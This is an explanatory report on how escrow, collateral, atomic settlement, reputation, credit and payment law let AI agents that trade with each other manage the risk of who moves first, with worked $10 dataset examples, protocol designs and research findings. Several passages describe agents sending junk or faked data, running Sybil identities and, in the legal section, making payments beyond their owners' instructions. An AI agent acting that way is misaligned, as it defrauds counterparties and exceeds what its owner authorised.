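# Escrow and Collateral as Substitutes for Trust Between AI Agents That Trade

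## The problem of who moves first, and five ways to solve it

Escrow, collateral and atomic settlement let parties trade when they have no particular reason to trust each other. In escrow, a third party or a program holds the buyer's payment until a stated condition is met. Collateral, also called a stake, bond or deposit, is something of value that a party locks up and can lose if it fails to perform. In atomic settlement, either both sides' transfers happen or neither does. House buyers, building contractors and securities exchanges have long used such arrangements. The newest users are AI agents, meaning software that can agree to a trade and pay or be paid without a person approving each step. Agents have begun to buy data, computing and services from one another, often with no shared history and no easy way to sue. People and firms usually rely on reputation and credit when they deal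 with strangers, and researchers and payment companies disagree about how far locked-up money can replace reputation and credit for agents.

### One trade, five ways

Suppose one agent wants to buy a dataset from another for $10. Each agent trades for an owner, which is a person or company, and the two owners may never have heard of each other. One side has to go first. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep the $10 and send nothing, or send junk. If the seller delivers first, the buyer can keep the data and not pay. If neither will take the risk, a sale that both wanted does not happen.

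Whether a payment can be reversed depends on the kind of money used. Someone who pays by card can often dispute the charge, and the bank may reverse it. Agents that pay over a blockchain, a ledger that many computers keep jointly, mostly use stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to keep the value of a currency, usually one US dollar. They do so partly because of cost. OpenZeppelin (2026), a smart-contract security company, cites a count in which 76% of agents' blockchain payments were smaller than the roughly 30 cents that a card payment costs in fees. A stablecoin payment soon reaches finality, the point after which nobody can reverse it. But Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of blockchain payments between agents, point out that a provider can receive a valid payment and still deliver nothing useful, because the ledger records the transfer and not the service.

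With reputation as the only safeguard, the buyer typically pays first and relies on the seller's record. It risks the full $10 from when the payment becomes final until it has opened and checked the file. That might take seconds for a table of prices, or weeks for data whose faults show only in use. The prospect of later business keeps the seller honest. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) treats reputation as a form of capital, which a good record builds by bringing in customers, a long one builds further, and an agent cashes in by cheating. If the seller cheats, this buyer gets nothing back, and the warning helps only later buyers.

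Credit reverses the order. The seller delivers now against a promise of $10 in, say, thirty days. Until it is paid, it risks losing the $10 to a dishonest buyer or to an honest one that runs out of money. Firms lend to each other like this because they know the debtor's name and can go to court. Something similar already exists among agents. Zhang and colleagues describe systems in which two agents exchange signed updates as they trade and settle the total later in a single blockchain payment. Unless the buyer has locked up money to cover that total, the seller is a lender, and its risk grows with every purchase.

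In an escrow, the buyer hands over the $10 at the start, but the seller does not receive it yet. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) defines escrow as conditional custody, in which neither party can reach the money alone. The holder can be a bank, a platform or, on a blockchain, a smart contract, which is a program that holds and moves money by fixed rules. After delivery, an evaluator decides whether the work meets the agreement, and the money goes to the seller or back to the buyer. The evaluator may be a company, another agent, a program that runs a fixed test, or even the buyer.

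The buyer's $10 sits idle from the start of the job until the decision, and the buyer loses it only if the holder fails or the evaluator wrongly approves bad work. The seller takes on a risk it did not have when the buyer paid first, because it can do the work and go unpaid if the evaluator wrongly rejects it. When the job delivers data, the buyer can keep a copy of whatever it has read even after a refund.

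Collateral can change what happens after a failure without changing who moves first. Suppose the buyer still pays first, but the seller has already locked $30 in a smart contract. If the seller sends junk and somebody establishes that it did, the contract takes some or all of the $30, which is called slashing. The buyer's $10 is at risk until then. Afterward, if the slashed money goes to the buyer, the buyer loses only the part of its payment that the money does not cover. The seller cannot use its $30 while a complaint is still possible, and it could lose all of it to a wrong finding. If the seller locked up some other token instead of a stablecoin, the contract also needs a price feed, a service that reports what an asset is worth. A wrong price can make the collateral look sufficient when it is not.

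Atomic settlement removes the first move because payment and goods change hands in one step or not at all, so neither side risks anything on the other's failure to perform. This works cleanly for two tokens on the same ledger, but a dataset is not a token and usually sits on someone's server. Zhang and colleagues describe partial solutions, in which a payment completes only when the seller releases a secret that depends on having done the work. Even then, a buyer that cannot check the data in advance risks $10 on its quality.

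### Two jobs for collateral

The $30 in the example could deter the seller from cheating or compensate the buyer when something goes wrong. Gatta and colleagues add a stake to their model for deterrence, because it raises what a cheat stands to lose. Hua and colleagues' definition is about compensation, since the pledged assets cover part of a loss without anyone having to go to court.

A stake large enough to deter cheating may be too small to compensate the buyer. Suppose a seller gains $10 by cheating, which it keeps even if caught, and there is an even chance that somebody proves the fraud. A $10 stake then costs a cheat $5 on average, so cheating still pays. The stake must exceed $20 to deter it. The deterrent is the same whether the slashed money goes to the buyer, goes into a common fund or is destroyed, but the buyer's compensation depends on where it goes. Now suppose the buyer used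 the bad data in a forecast and lost $500. A $21 stake would have deterred a calculating cheat, but it covers only about 4% of the loss.

Both kinds of protection also cost the honest seller something. In the model of Gatta and colleagues, a larger stake can reduce the temptation to cheat while making honest operation more expensive.

### What changes when the traders are software

The most obvious difference is that software can open a new account in moments, whereas a trader in a small town cannot easily become somebody else. Suppose the dataset seller expects $40 of future profit under its present name, and would earn $35 under a new one after setup costs and a slow first few weeks. Its good record is then worth only $5 more than a blank one, so stealing $10 is profitable. If the new name would earn only $20, stealing would lose it money. In Gatta and colleagues' terms, the value that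 misconduct destroys, plus the cost of recovering from it, plus any stake, must exceed the immediate gain. *Tempting the Agent* is a theoretical model and does not measure how often agents do this, but its logic is hard to dispute. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) likewise recommends reputation mechanisms for agents, provided that their identities persist. One party can also run many accounts that pose as independent, known as Sybil identities, and have them vouch for each other.

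Speed makes the problem bigger. An agent that buys one faulty $10 dataset every minute spends $14,400 in a day. Hodge (2026) notes in *Who's Actually Paying?* that no person reviews a payment signed by an agent before it goes out, so there is no point at which to apply the usual holds and confirmation steps. Arbitrators and cancellation periods still help, but according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* they can undo a bad agreement only at human speed.

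Some errors are unintentional. The selling agent may misread the request and send last year's figures in good faith. Hua and colleagues argue that language models inherently behave randomly, so no training can entirely remove the possibility of failure. If they are right, deterrence is limited. The threat of losing a stake may persuade an owner to test its agent more carefully, but it cannot stop the agent from making a mistake it is unaware of. Compensation, however, works the same way whether the failure was fraud or accident.

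Finally, the buyer may not know who owns the agent on the other side. Hodge reports that owners can declare themselves in public agent registries, but that most do not and nobody verifies the claims. Zhang and colleagues observe that a cryptographic signature shows which key approved an action but not who is responsible for it. This matters most for credit, because a lender that cannot identify the debtor has nobody to pursue.

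### The protocols agents use

Several companies and standards groups have published protocols, shared rules that let agents from different makers deal with one another. Three of them concern payment:

- x402 makes payment part of an ordinary web request, so that software can buy a resource at the moment it asks for it. Coinbase, the cryptocurrency company, began the protocol, and the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new foundation with 40 members had taken it over.
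- AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, produces signed records of what an owner authorised an agent to buy. Google contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance (2026), a standards body.
- MPP, the Machine Payments Protocol, lets agents pay for services without a checkout page, as Stripe's *MPP* documentation explains. Stripe wrote it with Tempo, a blockchain startup, and Fortune (2026) reported that Visa developed the specifications for card payments.

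Two more are proposed standards for smart contracts on Ethereum, a public blockchain. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) defines registries for agents' identities, customer feedback and independent checks of their work. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) defines a job in which a smart contract holds the buyer's payment until an evaluator approves or rejects the result.

The trade is still small, and much of what looks like trade is not. Hodge, writing for the blockchain-analysis firm TRM Labs, counted $52.7 million in 198.9 million x402 payments since May 2025, or about 27 cents each. Hodge then removed accounts paying themselves, bulk transfers and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million, about half the total. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of that, or roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents rather than simple scripts. The true figure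 could be higher, because Hodge's tests would miss an agent that keeps buying the same thing at the same price.

Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, studied 280 days of x402 payments on one blockchain, Base. Of 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million, 21% went round in closed loops, and a further 64% passed between linked accounts. The linked accounts need not be fraudulent, as a platform that manages wallets for its customers would leave a similar trace. The average payment was about 32 cents, so the $10 dataset is a large purchase in this market, and any protection has to be very cheap to be worth using on a typical sale. A long list of past sales is also weak evidence of honesty, because a party can inflate its own record without paying even the network fees. Facilitators, the services that check x402 payments and submit them to the blockchain for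 sellers, paid those fees on all 136.7 million payments, at a total cost of about $356,000, or roughly a quarter of a cent per payment.

### Three views, six questions

One view is that escrow and collateral can replace trust between agents. *The Agent Economy* (2026) assumes that nobody can take an agent to court, and that an agent faces little penalty for breaking a contract beyond termination. A smart contract can instead serve as the agreement, the escrow agent and the court. In the paper's example, which resembles the dataset sale, the seller submits a cryptographic proof that it has done the work, and the contract checks the proof and releases the payment. The parties need to trust only the code and the blockchain that runs it.

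A second view is that reputation, credit and law are still necessary because there is always a person or institution behind the agent. Gong (2026) argues in *Agent-to-Agent Finance* that this owner remains the legal principal even when software does the trading. Gong thinks programmable payment can remove particular frictions, but traders also need to know who authorised a purchase, within what limits, and who is responsible for it afterwards. A buyer who receives junk wants a way to reach the seller's owner, and smart contracts alone don't provide one.

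Hua and colleagues take a third position, adding insurers and screening to collateral. They compare agents with other risky lines of work: building contractors post performance bonds, doctors carry liability insurance, and traders on financial markets put up margin, which is collateral against losses on open trades. They think escrow is enough for a job like the dataset sale, where the buyer risks only the fee. When an agent must handle the buyer's money before anyone can check the result, as in currency trading, they want an underwriter to agree, for a fee, to pay for a specified loss. The underwriter may demand collateral from the seller before it accepts the risk. Two of the seven authors work at t54.ai, which publishes the code for this scheme.

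The three positions come apart over six questions:

1. Can payment and delivery happen as one step? Where they can, there is no first move left to protect, and much of the case for the other arrangements falls away.
2. Who decides whether the seller did the work? Escrow and collateral both wait on somebody's finding, so a buyer that no longer has to trust the seller may have to trust the evaluator instead.
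3. Is the money safe while a third party or a program holds it? A fault in a smart contract can cost two honest traders the payment.
4. How much collateral is enough, and what does it cost? A seller that must lock up $30 to sell a $10 dataset may decide not to bother.
5. What happens when the collateral runs out? Clearinghouses, the institutions that stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, have had to answer this with real losses.
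6. Can reputation and credit work when identities are cheap? If they cannot, anyone who wants to keep them has to find a way of tying each agent to an owner who cannot simply start again under another name.

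## The case that escrow and collateral can replace trust

An agent that cheats is hard to punish afterwards. *The Agent Economy* argues that nobody can shame an agent, imprison it or usefully fine it. People who think escrow and collateral can replace trust conclude that the penalty has to be in place before the trade starts, in a program that will apply it whoever the parties are.

### Why lock the money up first

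The best argument for deposits is that many trades between agents are too small to sue over, even if every agent has an owner with a known address. The average x402 payment on Base was about 32 cents, and *The Agent Economy* expects agents to pay a tenth of a cent for a single answer from a model. A seller that cheats 10,000 buyers out of 32 cents each keeps $3,200, because no buyer has lost enough to justify hiring a lawyer.

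A deposit can deter a seller that would otherwise escape a bad record by changing its name. The seller hands over the deposit before it decides whether to cheat, and opening a new account doesn't bring it back. The deposit also protects the first trade between two strangers, when neither has a record to check.

A program that holds money in escrow only has to check whether a condition is met, so it doesn't have to judge whether either party is trustworthy. Human intermediaries learn more about the parties and charge fees. Goharshady (2021), in *Irrationality, Extortion, or Trusted Third-parties*, notes that Amazon takes between 6% and 25% of an item's price, and that intermediaries also see both sides' personal data and past purchases. Goharshady argues against escrow without an intermediary, but agrees about why people want it.

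In a 1983 article on credible commitments, the economist Oliver Williamson compared deposits of this kind to hostages. A supplier that must buy special machinery to serve one customer will refuse the work or charge extra for the risk if the customer can walk away. If the customer hands over something it would lose by walking away, its promise becomes believable, and it can get a better price.

Williamson also saw that whoever holds a valuable hostage has a reason to provoke a breach and keep it. A hostage is safer if it matters a great deal to the giver but is worth little to the holder. Several of the designs below follow this rule by destroying forfeited money instead of paying it to the other side.

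*Offer Safety*, from the smart-contract company Agoric, uses Williamson's idea of opportunism, or "self-interest seeking with guile", to describe a party that takes delivery and does not pay. Its remedy is for both sides to put their assets into a smart contract, so that neither has to hand anything to the other first. *Solving the Buyer and Seller's Dilemma* (Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, 2018) mentions an older precedent for deposits on both sides. Julius Caesar wrote that the Belgae, a group of tribes in northern Gaul, exchanged hostages when they allied against Rome. Caesar's tribes and Williamson's firms knew whom they were dealing with, though, and it was the smart-contract designers who extended these ideas to anonymous software.

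### ERC-8183, where one side locks money

ERC-8183, the draft Ethereum standard from Crapis and colleagues, is about as simple as an escrow for agents can be. It uses "client" for the buyer and "provider" for the seller. When the client creates a job, it chooses a single blockchain address as the evaluator, and it may choose its own address.

For the $10 dataset, the client creates a job with a description, an evaluator and a deadline. It can name the provider then or after collecting bids. Once both sides agree on $10, the client pays that amount into the contract. The client must state the expected price when it pays, so the payment fails if the price has changed at the last minute. The provider then does the work and records a reference to it, such as a hash (a short fingerprint computed from a file, which changes if the file does). The evaluator approves or rejects the result.

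A job is always in one of six states:

| State | Where the $10 is | Who can move the job on |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client, to Funded by paying in, or to Rejected |
| Funded | In the contract | The provider, to Submitted; the evaluator, to Rejected; after the deadline anyone, to Expired |
| Submitted | In the contract | The evaluator, to Completed or Rejected; after the deadline anyone, to Expired |
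| Completed | With the provider, less any fees | Nobody |
| Rejected | With the client | Nobody |
| Expired | With the client | Nobody |

A client that has paid in cannot withdraw the money on its own before the deadline, which gives some protection to a provider that has started work. If nothing happens by then, for instance because the evaluator never responds, the client can get its $10 back. Developers can attach programs called hooks that add conditions to a job and can block most of its steps, but the standard forbids hooks on the refund, so a faulty hook cannot trap the money permanently.

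That guarantee puts the provider at risk. If the provider delivers the dataset on time but the evaluator doesn't look at it before the deadline, the job expires and the $10 goes back to the client, which may also have the file. The provider can't appeal, because the standard has no process for disputes and treats an expiry as final. A client that named itself as evaluator can get its money back just by waiting. A careful provider would therefore check who the evaluator is, and how much time it will have, before doing any work.

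Only the client locks money, so a provider caught sending junk loses nothing in the contract except the sale. That may be enough for a $10 file, since the client gets its $10 back. Escrow protects the client much less in one of the specification's examples, where a client hires a provider to exchange one token for another. The fee sits in escrow, while the capital goes to the provider at the start. The provider must deposit the exchanged tokens before it can submit the job, but if it never submits, the refund covers only the fee.

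Crapis and colleagues do not claim that the contract is enough by itself. They advise adding reputation or staking for high-value jobs, because a malicious evaluator could approve or reject work arbitrarily. They also recommend recording each job's outcome in the ERC-8004 registries, so that a completed job counts in the provider's favour. They leave both for others to add.

### Deposits from both sides

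The documentation for Solidity, the main language for writing Ethereum contracts, includes a teaching example in which the buyer and seller each lock up twice the price. For a $10 item, the seller deposits $20, and then the buyer puts in $20, of which $10 is the price and $10 is a deposit. When the buyer confirms that the item has arrived, the buyer gets the $10 deposit back and the seller gets $30, which is the seller's own deposit plus the price. If the buyer never confirms, all $40 stays locked in the contract and each side loses the $20 it put in. This is meant to give both sides a reason to resolve the sale.

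The documentation states that the contract "does not solve the problem". Vyper's *Safe Remote Purchases*, a translation of the example into another contract language, warns readers not to use it in production without thorough review and notes that other designs would tie up less money.

In an early version, which the developer chriseth posted online and other programmers were discussing in November 2015, the seller could also cancel after both deposits were in, and each side would get its $20 back. The later example has no such step, so, as Goharshady notes, the money stays locked even if both parties agree that the item never arrived.

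BitHalo, a Bitcoin system, had both the buyer and the seller report whether the item arrived. In the version that Goharshady analyses, the buyer locks $20 and the seller $10 for a $10 item. If their reports after the delivery period agree, the contract pays out accordingly. If they disagree, it destroys all the locked money. *The exploding Nash 2-of-2 NashX equilibrium* describes a similar arrangement in which both sides put up the full value of the trade and lose it if either is unhappy. Nobody gains from a dispute, which removes Williamson's worry about the holder of the hostage.

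Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari improved on this for digital goods, where the contract can check some facts itself. The seller publishes the price and the hash of the file, and makes a deposit. The buyer pays the price plus a deposit of its own. The seller then sends the file, encrypted and signed, outside the blockchain. The buyer decrypts it, compares its hash with the published one, and accepts if they match. If they don't, the buyer forwards the seller's signed message to the contract, which repeats the check. If the seller sent the wrong file, the buyer gets back its payment and deposit, and the contract uses the seller's deposit to cover the cost of the check and destroys the rest. If the complaint was false, the contract does the same with the buyer's deposit, and the seller gets paid.

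The table shows what happens to the money in each design when the price is $10. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari's paper leaves the size of the deposits open, so the table uses $10 for each. "Loses" counts only money, not the value of the item.

| Design | Buyer locks | Seller locks | After a good sale | In a stalemate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-8183 | $10 | Nothing | Seller receives $10 | Buyer gets $10 back at the deadline |
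| Solidity example | $20 | $20 | Buyer receives $10, seller $30 | Each loses $20 |
| BitHalo | $20 | $10 | Buyer receives $10, seller $20 | Buyer loses $20, seller $10 |
| Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari | $20 | $10 | Buyer receives $10, seller $20 | Buyer loses $20, seller $10, but only if the buyer goes silent or the contract cannot read the evidence |

Working backwards from the buyer's final choice shows why both sides do best by being honest in the last design. If the right file is worth $12 to the buyer and has arrived, accepting it leaves the buyer $2 ahead. A false complaint fails because the hashes match, and the buyer loses its deposit and ends up $8 behind. Staying silent also leaves it $8 behind. If the wrong file has arrived, a complaint recovers the full $20. The seller can work this out in advance, so it expects to earn $10 by sending the right file and lose $10 by sending the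 wrong one. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari show that honest play on both sides is the game's only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither side would want to depart from at any step. In theory, any deposit above zero is enough.

The proof works only if the buyer already knows the hash of the right file. This is possible for a film or a published dataset that somebody has already examined, but not for a forecast, a translation or an answer from a model, because nobody can compute the hash of something that does not exist yet. A matching hash also doesn't show that the figures in the file are accurate. Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari say that if the buyer cannot verify delivery independently, the problem may be impossible to solve without a trusted third party.

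### Holding the other side's deposit hostage

Deposits on both sides let each party threaten the other. On a blockchain, one party declares first whether the item arrived, and everybody can see that declaration. The usual defence of a contract like BitHalo's treats the two declarations as simultaneous. Under that assumption, if the item arrived, each side does best by saying so as long as the other does too.

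Goharshady shows how either party can cheat under this contract. Suppose the seller sends nothing but declares that the item was delivered. If the buyer disputes this, the contract destroys everything it holds and the buyer loses $20. If the buyer accepts the lie, it loses only $10, so a buyer that cares only about money accepts it and the seller gains $10. A buyer can also cheat by declaring that an item it received never came. The seller must then either concede, which gives the item away for free, or contest the claim and lose its $10 deposit as well as the item.

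The Solidity example has a similar problem, because only the buyer can release the money. If the buyer never does, it loses the $10 it would have received, while the seller loses $30. That puts an honest seller in a weak position if the buyer demands something extra before releasing the money.

Goharshady shows that extortion remains possible even if the contract hides each declaration until both are in, as blockchain auctions do with bids. A bidder wants to keep its bid secret, but an extorting party wants its choice known and can simply reveal it to the other side. The paper then argues that any escrow contract for physical goods must rely on a third party, leave at least one side open to extortion, or assume that people will punish a cheat even at their own expense.

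The result applies only to goods whose arrival no program can observe, which mostly excludes a file with a known hash. But the same problem can arise when such a file is unreadable. Under the rules of Asgaonkar and Krishnamachari, a contract that receives an unreadable message cannot tell which side produced it, so it destroys both deposits and the payment. Reporting an unreadable file therefore costs the buyer $20, while accepting it costs $10, so the buyer again loses less by accepting.

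The assumption about self-interest may also not hold when the traders are software. An owner could set its agent never to confirm a delivery that did not happen, whatever the refusal costs, and a program may keep to such a rule better than a person would. But the rule deters a seller from cheating only if the seller knows about it and believes the agent will follow it. The easiest way for the agent to convince the seller is to have a record of refusing, in which case the deposits still depend on reputation.

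Most designers have responded by bringing back a third party, but only for disputes. A comment in chriseth's early code suggested adding an arbitrator. Schwartzbach (2020), in *An Incentive-Compatible Smart Contract for Decentralized Commerce*, worked out when this is enough. In that contract, the buyer puts the price in escrow and the seller deposits nothing. If the item doesn't arrive, the buyer can open a dispute by wagering that an arbiter will believe the buyer's claim. The seller must then concede or match the wager. The winner gets the price and their wager back, and the loser's wager pays the arbiter.

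The wager must be large enough that a cheating seller won't contest a complaint, but small enough that an honest seller will contest a false one. Suppose the price is $10 and the arbiter gets one case in four wrong. A cheating seller that contests the complaint has a one-in-four chance of winning $10 and a three-in-four chance of losing its wager, so it will give up if the wager is above $3.33. An honest seller facing a false complaint has the opposite odds, so it will fight if the wager is below $30. In general, if γ is the arbiter's error rate and x the price, the wager must lie between xγ/(1 − γ) and x(1 − γ)/γ. At an error rate of 40% the range shrinks to between $6.67 and $15, and at 50% it disappears. The arbiter can therefore be wrong often, as long as it favours the honest side more than half the time. If both parties know this, they should rarely need the arbiter.

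Franke's *Dispute resolution*, a help page for the payments company Request Finance, describes a cruder answer. Either side can freeze the escrow, which locks the money for 12 months and then returns it to the client. The freeze is meant to push both sides to settle, but it costs the contractor far more. At 5% interest, freezing $10 for a year costs the client about 50 cents, while the contractor loses the full $10.

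### Stakes for AI agents

Recent proposals ask agents to put up collateral without asking the same of their customers. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, proposes that an agent deposit a bond in escrow before it may accept high-consequence tasks. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the bond goes automatically to the harmed party or to an insurance pool. For ordinary payments on complex work, the paper suggests using an AI judge to read the output and the contract's terms, then return a pass or a fail that the smart contract acts on. It adds that such judges would need protection against manipulation and should come from independent bodies.

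An agent would lose its bond only if it were at fault. If it made an honest mistake despite taking care, it would keep the bond, and the customer would have to seek compensation elsewhere. Tomašev and colleagues do not expect collateral to replace trust. In their scheme, an agent cannot enter the market until somebody has verified its owner's legal identity, and bonds are used alongside reputation systems, human overseers and legal liability. They propose this for a controlled market that does not yet exist.

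*The Agent Economy* goes further toward independence, but a new agent has nothing to pledge. The paper's solution is to let agents stake their reputation, so that a default damages a score built from past work. A damaged score can't compensate the buyer, though, and the threat of one does little to deter an agent that can easily replace its identity. Even this paper, the boldest case for replacing trust with collateral, recommends relying at first on the owner's liability when an agent causes serious harm, and moving gradually toward insurance and stakes.

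*PACT* (Sharma, 2026) has the most detailed design. It is an internet draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards. A buyer announces a job, and sellers send sealed bids that commit them to a price and a bond. The lowest bidder normally wins but receives the second-lowest price, which gives each seller a reason to bid the lowest price it would accept. Both sides then sign a contract, the buyer locks the payment in escrow, and the seller posts its bond.

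Payment in PACT then comes early. The seller gets its money on delivery, and a challenge period begins during which anyone can submit proof of fraud. A challenger must put up a stake too, and loses it if the challenge fails, which limits frivolous complaints. What counts as proof depends on the kind of work:

- For code or data processing, the challenger runs the job again and shows that the result differs.
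- For work done inside tamper-resistant hardware, the proof is a missing match in the hardware's signed report.
- For a model's output, the seller supplies a cryptographic proof that a particular model produced it. Sharma considers this practical only for models of up to roughly a billion parameters, which is small.
- For matters of taste or judgment, a panel of jurors decides, and those on the losing side forfeit stakes of their own.

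Suppose the seller of the $10 dataset posted a $30 bond and somebody proves fraud. The buyer gets back whatever part of the $10 the seller has not yet spent. The bond pays the challenger's costs and a small reward, and the rest goes to a neutral account, because Sharma does not allow it to go to either party. So if the seller has already spent the $10, the buyer may recover very little, even though the seller has lost $30. The rule makes sense because a buyer that could collect the bond would have a reason to invent a fraud, which is the danger Williamson described. But it means the bond works mainly as a deterrent, and a buyer that wants compensation needs something else.

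PACT also covers subcontracting, which simpler escrows do not. If the dataset seller hires a second agent to clean the data and that agent cheats, the second agent's bond is used first to compensate the original buyer. If that is not enough, the seller's own bond is at risk. A seller that subcontracts therefore has good reason to care whom it hires.

Sharma also gives reputation a role. After each settlement, both sides sign a record of the contract, and an agent's reputation is the collection of these records. Faking a record requires a real contract with real money in it, but a party that trades with itself gets the price and the bond back at the end, so it loses only the fees and the use of its money until then.

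## The case that reputation, credit and law must remain

A smart contract can release money only on a condition that somebody wrote down in advance. People who think reputation, credit and law must remain base their case on this limit, because buyers leave much of what they want unwritten.

### What the contract leaves out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what should happen in some situations that could arise. *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a briefing from the US law firm Goodwin, gives the example of an agent that books a flight meeting every preference its owner chose, but with a connection that leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The owner never asked for enough time to make the connection, because a human travel agent would have known to allow it.

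The dataset sale has the same problem. A program can check that the file has 10,000 rows, the right columns and no blanks. The seller can pass all these checks with figures that are a year old or that the buyer already has. The buyer could add rules against both, but would have to think of them first, and few buyers will write a long specification for a $10 file.

Firms also leave much out of their contracts, and mostly cope. For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business* (1963), Macaulay interviewed 68 business people and lawyers, mostly from companies with plants in Wisconsin. One large packaging manufacturer had audited its orders and found that, depending on the year, 59.5% to 75% had no agreed terms or formed no binding contract. The buyer and seller typically each sent a form with its own small print on the back, and nobody compared the two.

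When something went wrong, people seldom looked at the contract. Macaulay asked ten purchasing agents about cancelled orders, and all of them expected to pay only the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel, although the law also entitled the seller to its lost profit. None of the purchasing agents and sales managers he asked about disputes had been in a case that went through trial. One said you don't read contract clauses at people you want to do business with again.

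ERC-8183 does not allow such a compromise, because all the money goes to one side or the other. A client that wanted to cancel and pay for the scrapped steel would have to send a separate payment, which the contract could not enforce.

Macaulay warned that the sample might be biased, but later studies of manufacturers and suppliers largely support the findings, as Macaulay recalls in Indisputably's *Stone Soup Mini-Course*. The findings are harder to apply to AI agents. The firms mostly bought products they could test, and some of the salesmen and purchasing agents had dealt with each other for 25 years. Buyers could also withhold payment until they were satisfied, which gave them some of the protection that escrow provides. The study is good evidence about long relationships, but we can learn little from it about two programs that meet once over a 32-cent purchase.

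### How future business enforces a promise

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when a seller would keep its promises if no court or other third party enforced them. In their model, buyers cannot check quality before they buy. A seller can cheat for one period, but then every buyer hears about it and stops buying from that seller.

Let H be the profit that an honest seller makes in every period, C the profit from cheating once, and r the interest rate per period. Honesty pays if

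H / r > C / (1 + r)

The left side is the value today of earning H forever, and the right side is the value today of earning C once. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of honest work, H is zero and every seller cheats. The price therefore has to stay above cost, so that a seller who cheats loses future profit.

Suppose good data costs $8 to produce, junk costs $1, and the interest rate is 5%. The seller makes one sale per period, but no more after selling junk. At a price of $8, an honest sale earns nothing and a dishonest one earns $7. At $8.35, honesty and cheating are equally profitable, because 35 cents a period forever and a single $7.35 at the end of the first period are both worth $7 today. At $10, the honest seller's $2 a period is worth $40 today, while cheating is worth less than $9. Adam Smith made a similar point in 1776, when he attributed the high wages of goldsmiths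 and jewellers to the precious materials that customers entrusted to them.

Reputation has a big advantage over a stake because nobody has to prove anything. If the data is accurate but useless, the buyer can go elsewhere next time, even if it could never persuade an evaluator to reject the file. The seller also doesn't have to lock up money, though buyers pay a little extra on every honest sale.

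Klein and Leffler's model depends on the strong assumptions that buyers share information freely and that a firm caught cheating cannot return to the industry under a new name. Returning under a new name is much easier for an agent than it was for a manufacturer in 1981. If buyers share information less freely, the price has to be higher.

A high enough price can keep a seller honest only if cheating wouldn't expand its sales too much before buyers find out. At 5% interest per period, the added sales must be less than 20 times its honest output. This limit matters more for software agents, because one could sell the same junk file to thousands of buyers at once. But software can also spread the news faster. If buyers hear within a day, then at 5% interest a year the limit rises to about 7,300 times.

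MacLeod reviews the research on incomplete contracts and concludes that how well repeat business works depends heavily on what is being sold, and that better law can often increase total output. Even economists who take reputation seriously therefore don't expect it to be enough on its own.

### Credit for agents without cash

Escrow works only if the buyer already has the money. Suppose an agent with $100 buys raw data for $10, cleans it and resells it for $15. If its suppliers insist on escrow, it can run at most ten jobs at once, or two if its customers also demand a separate $30 stake for each job. If suppliers instead gave it thirty days to pay and customers required no stake, it could pay the $10 out of the $15 and take far more orders with the same cash.

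Some borrowers won't pay. The sellers Macaulay studied set aside reserves for bad debts and could sell some of their unpaid bills, and buyers who paid late risked a bad report from credit-rating services such as Dun and Bradstreet. A bad report hurts a debtor only if it keeps the same name, so a lender to an AI agent would need to know who owns it.

### What the law can reach

*Trust Me, I'm an Agent* (Birch, 2026) points out that agents have no money, rights or liabilities, at least for now. Contract law, like Gong, focuses on their owners instead. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects such contracts, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

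US payment law generally holds owners to what their agents do, at least in disputes with their banks. According to the law firm Goodwin, a consumer who gives an agent the credentials for a bank account has presumably authorised its transfers under Regulation E, even those that go beyond what the consumer intended. *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, by the law firm FBT Gibbons, gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price, a payment the consumer may have no right to dispute as unauthorised. Credit cards give more protection, because Regulation Z lets cardholders dispute charges for goods that they did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. For business payments, Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed security procedure in good faith.

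The law is much less clear about who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions and the owner blames the agent's supplier. Goodwin expects courts to decide case by case. A New York enforcement attorney argued that AI providers should bear these losses, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026). The UK Treasury's consultation on agentic payments closed in October 2026, and Chargeflow (2026), a payment-dispute company, found no published response by mid-November.

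In principle, the buyer of a junk dataset can pursue the owner of the agent that sold it. But the owner may be a shell company, in which case the agent's credential is, in Birch's phrase, "a well-signed statement about nobody". Even when the buyer knows who the owner is, a $10 loss isn't worth suing over. An identified owner can still be penalized without a lawsuit, because a payment company that receives even a few hundred small complaints can stop serving both the seller and its owner.

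### Chargebacks and registered agents

Card networks already work much like this. In a chargeback, the buyer's bank refunds the buyer and passes the loss to the merchant's bank, and ultimately to the merchant, unless the merchant can show that the buyer properly authorised the purchase (Davis Wright Tremaine, *The Next AI Frontier*, 2025). Because buyers can often get their money back after paying, nobody has to lock it up in the meantime. A merchant that attracts too many chargebacks risks penalties or losing its ability to take cards. Visa processed 106 million disputes in 2025, up 35% since 2019, according to The Green Sheet.

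To extend this system to agents, the networks first want to identify each agent. Visa requires companies whose agents make payments to register, verify the owner's instructions, enforce limits and keep records. Its Trusted Agent Protocol has three signed elements: one shows that the network has approved the agent, another links the agent to a known customer, and a third secures the payment details. Birch reports that Mastercard's position is that only registered agents can transact. American Express has gone further by promising to cover mistaken purchases by registered agents, according to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*.

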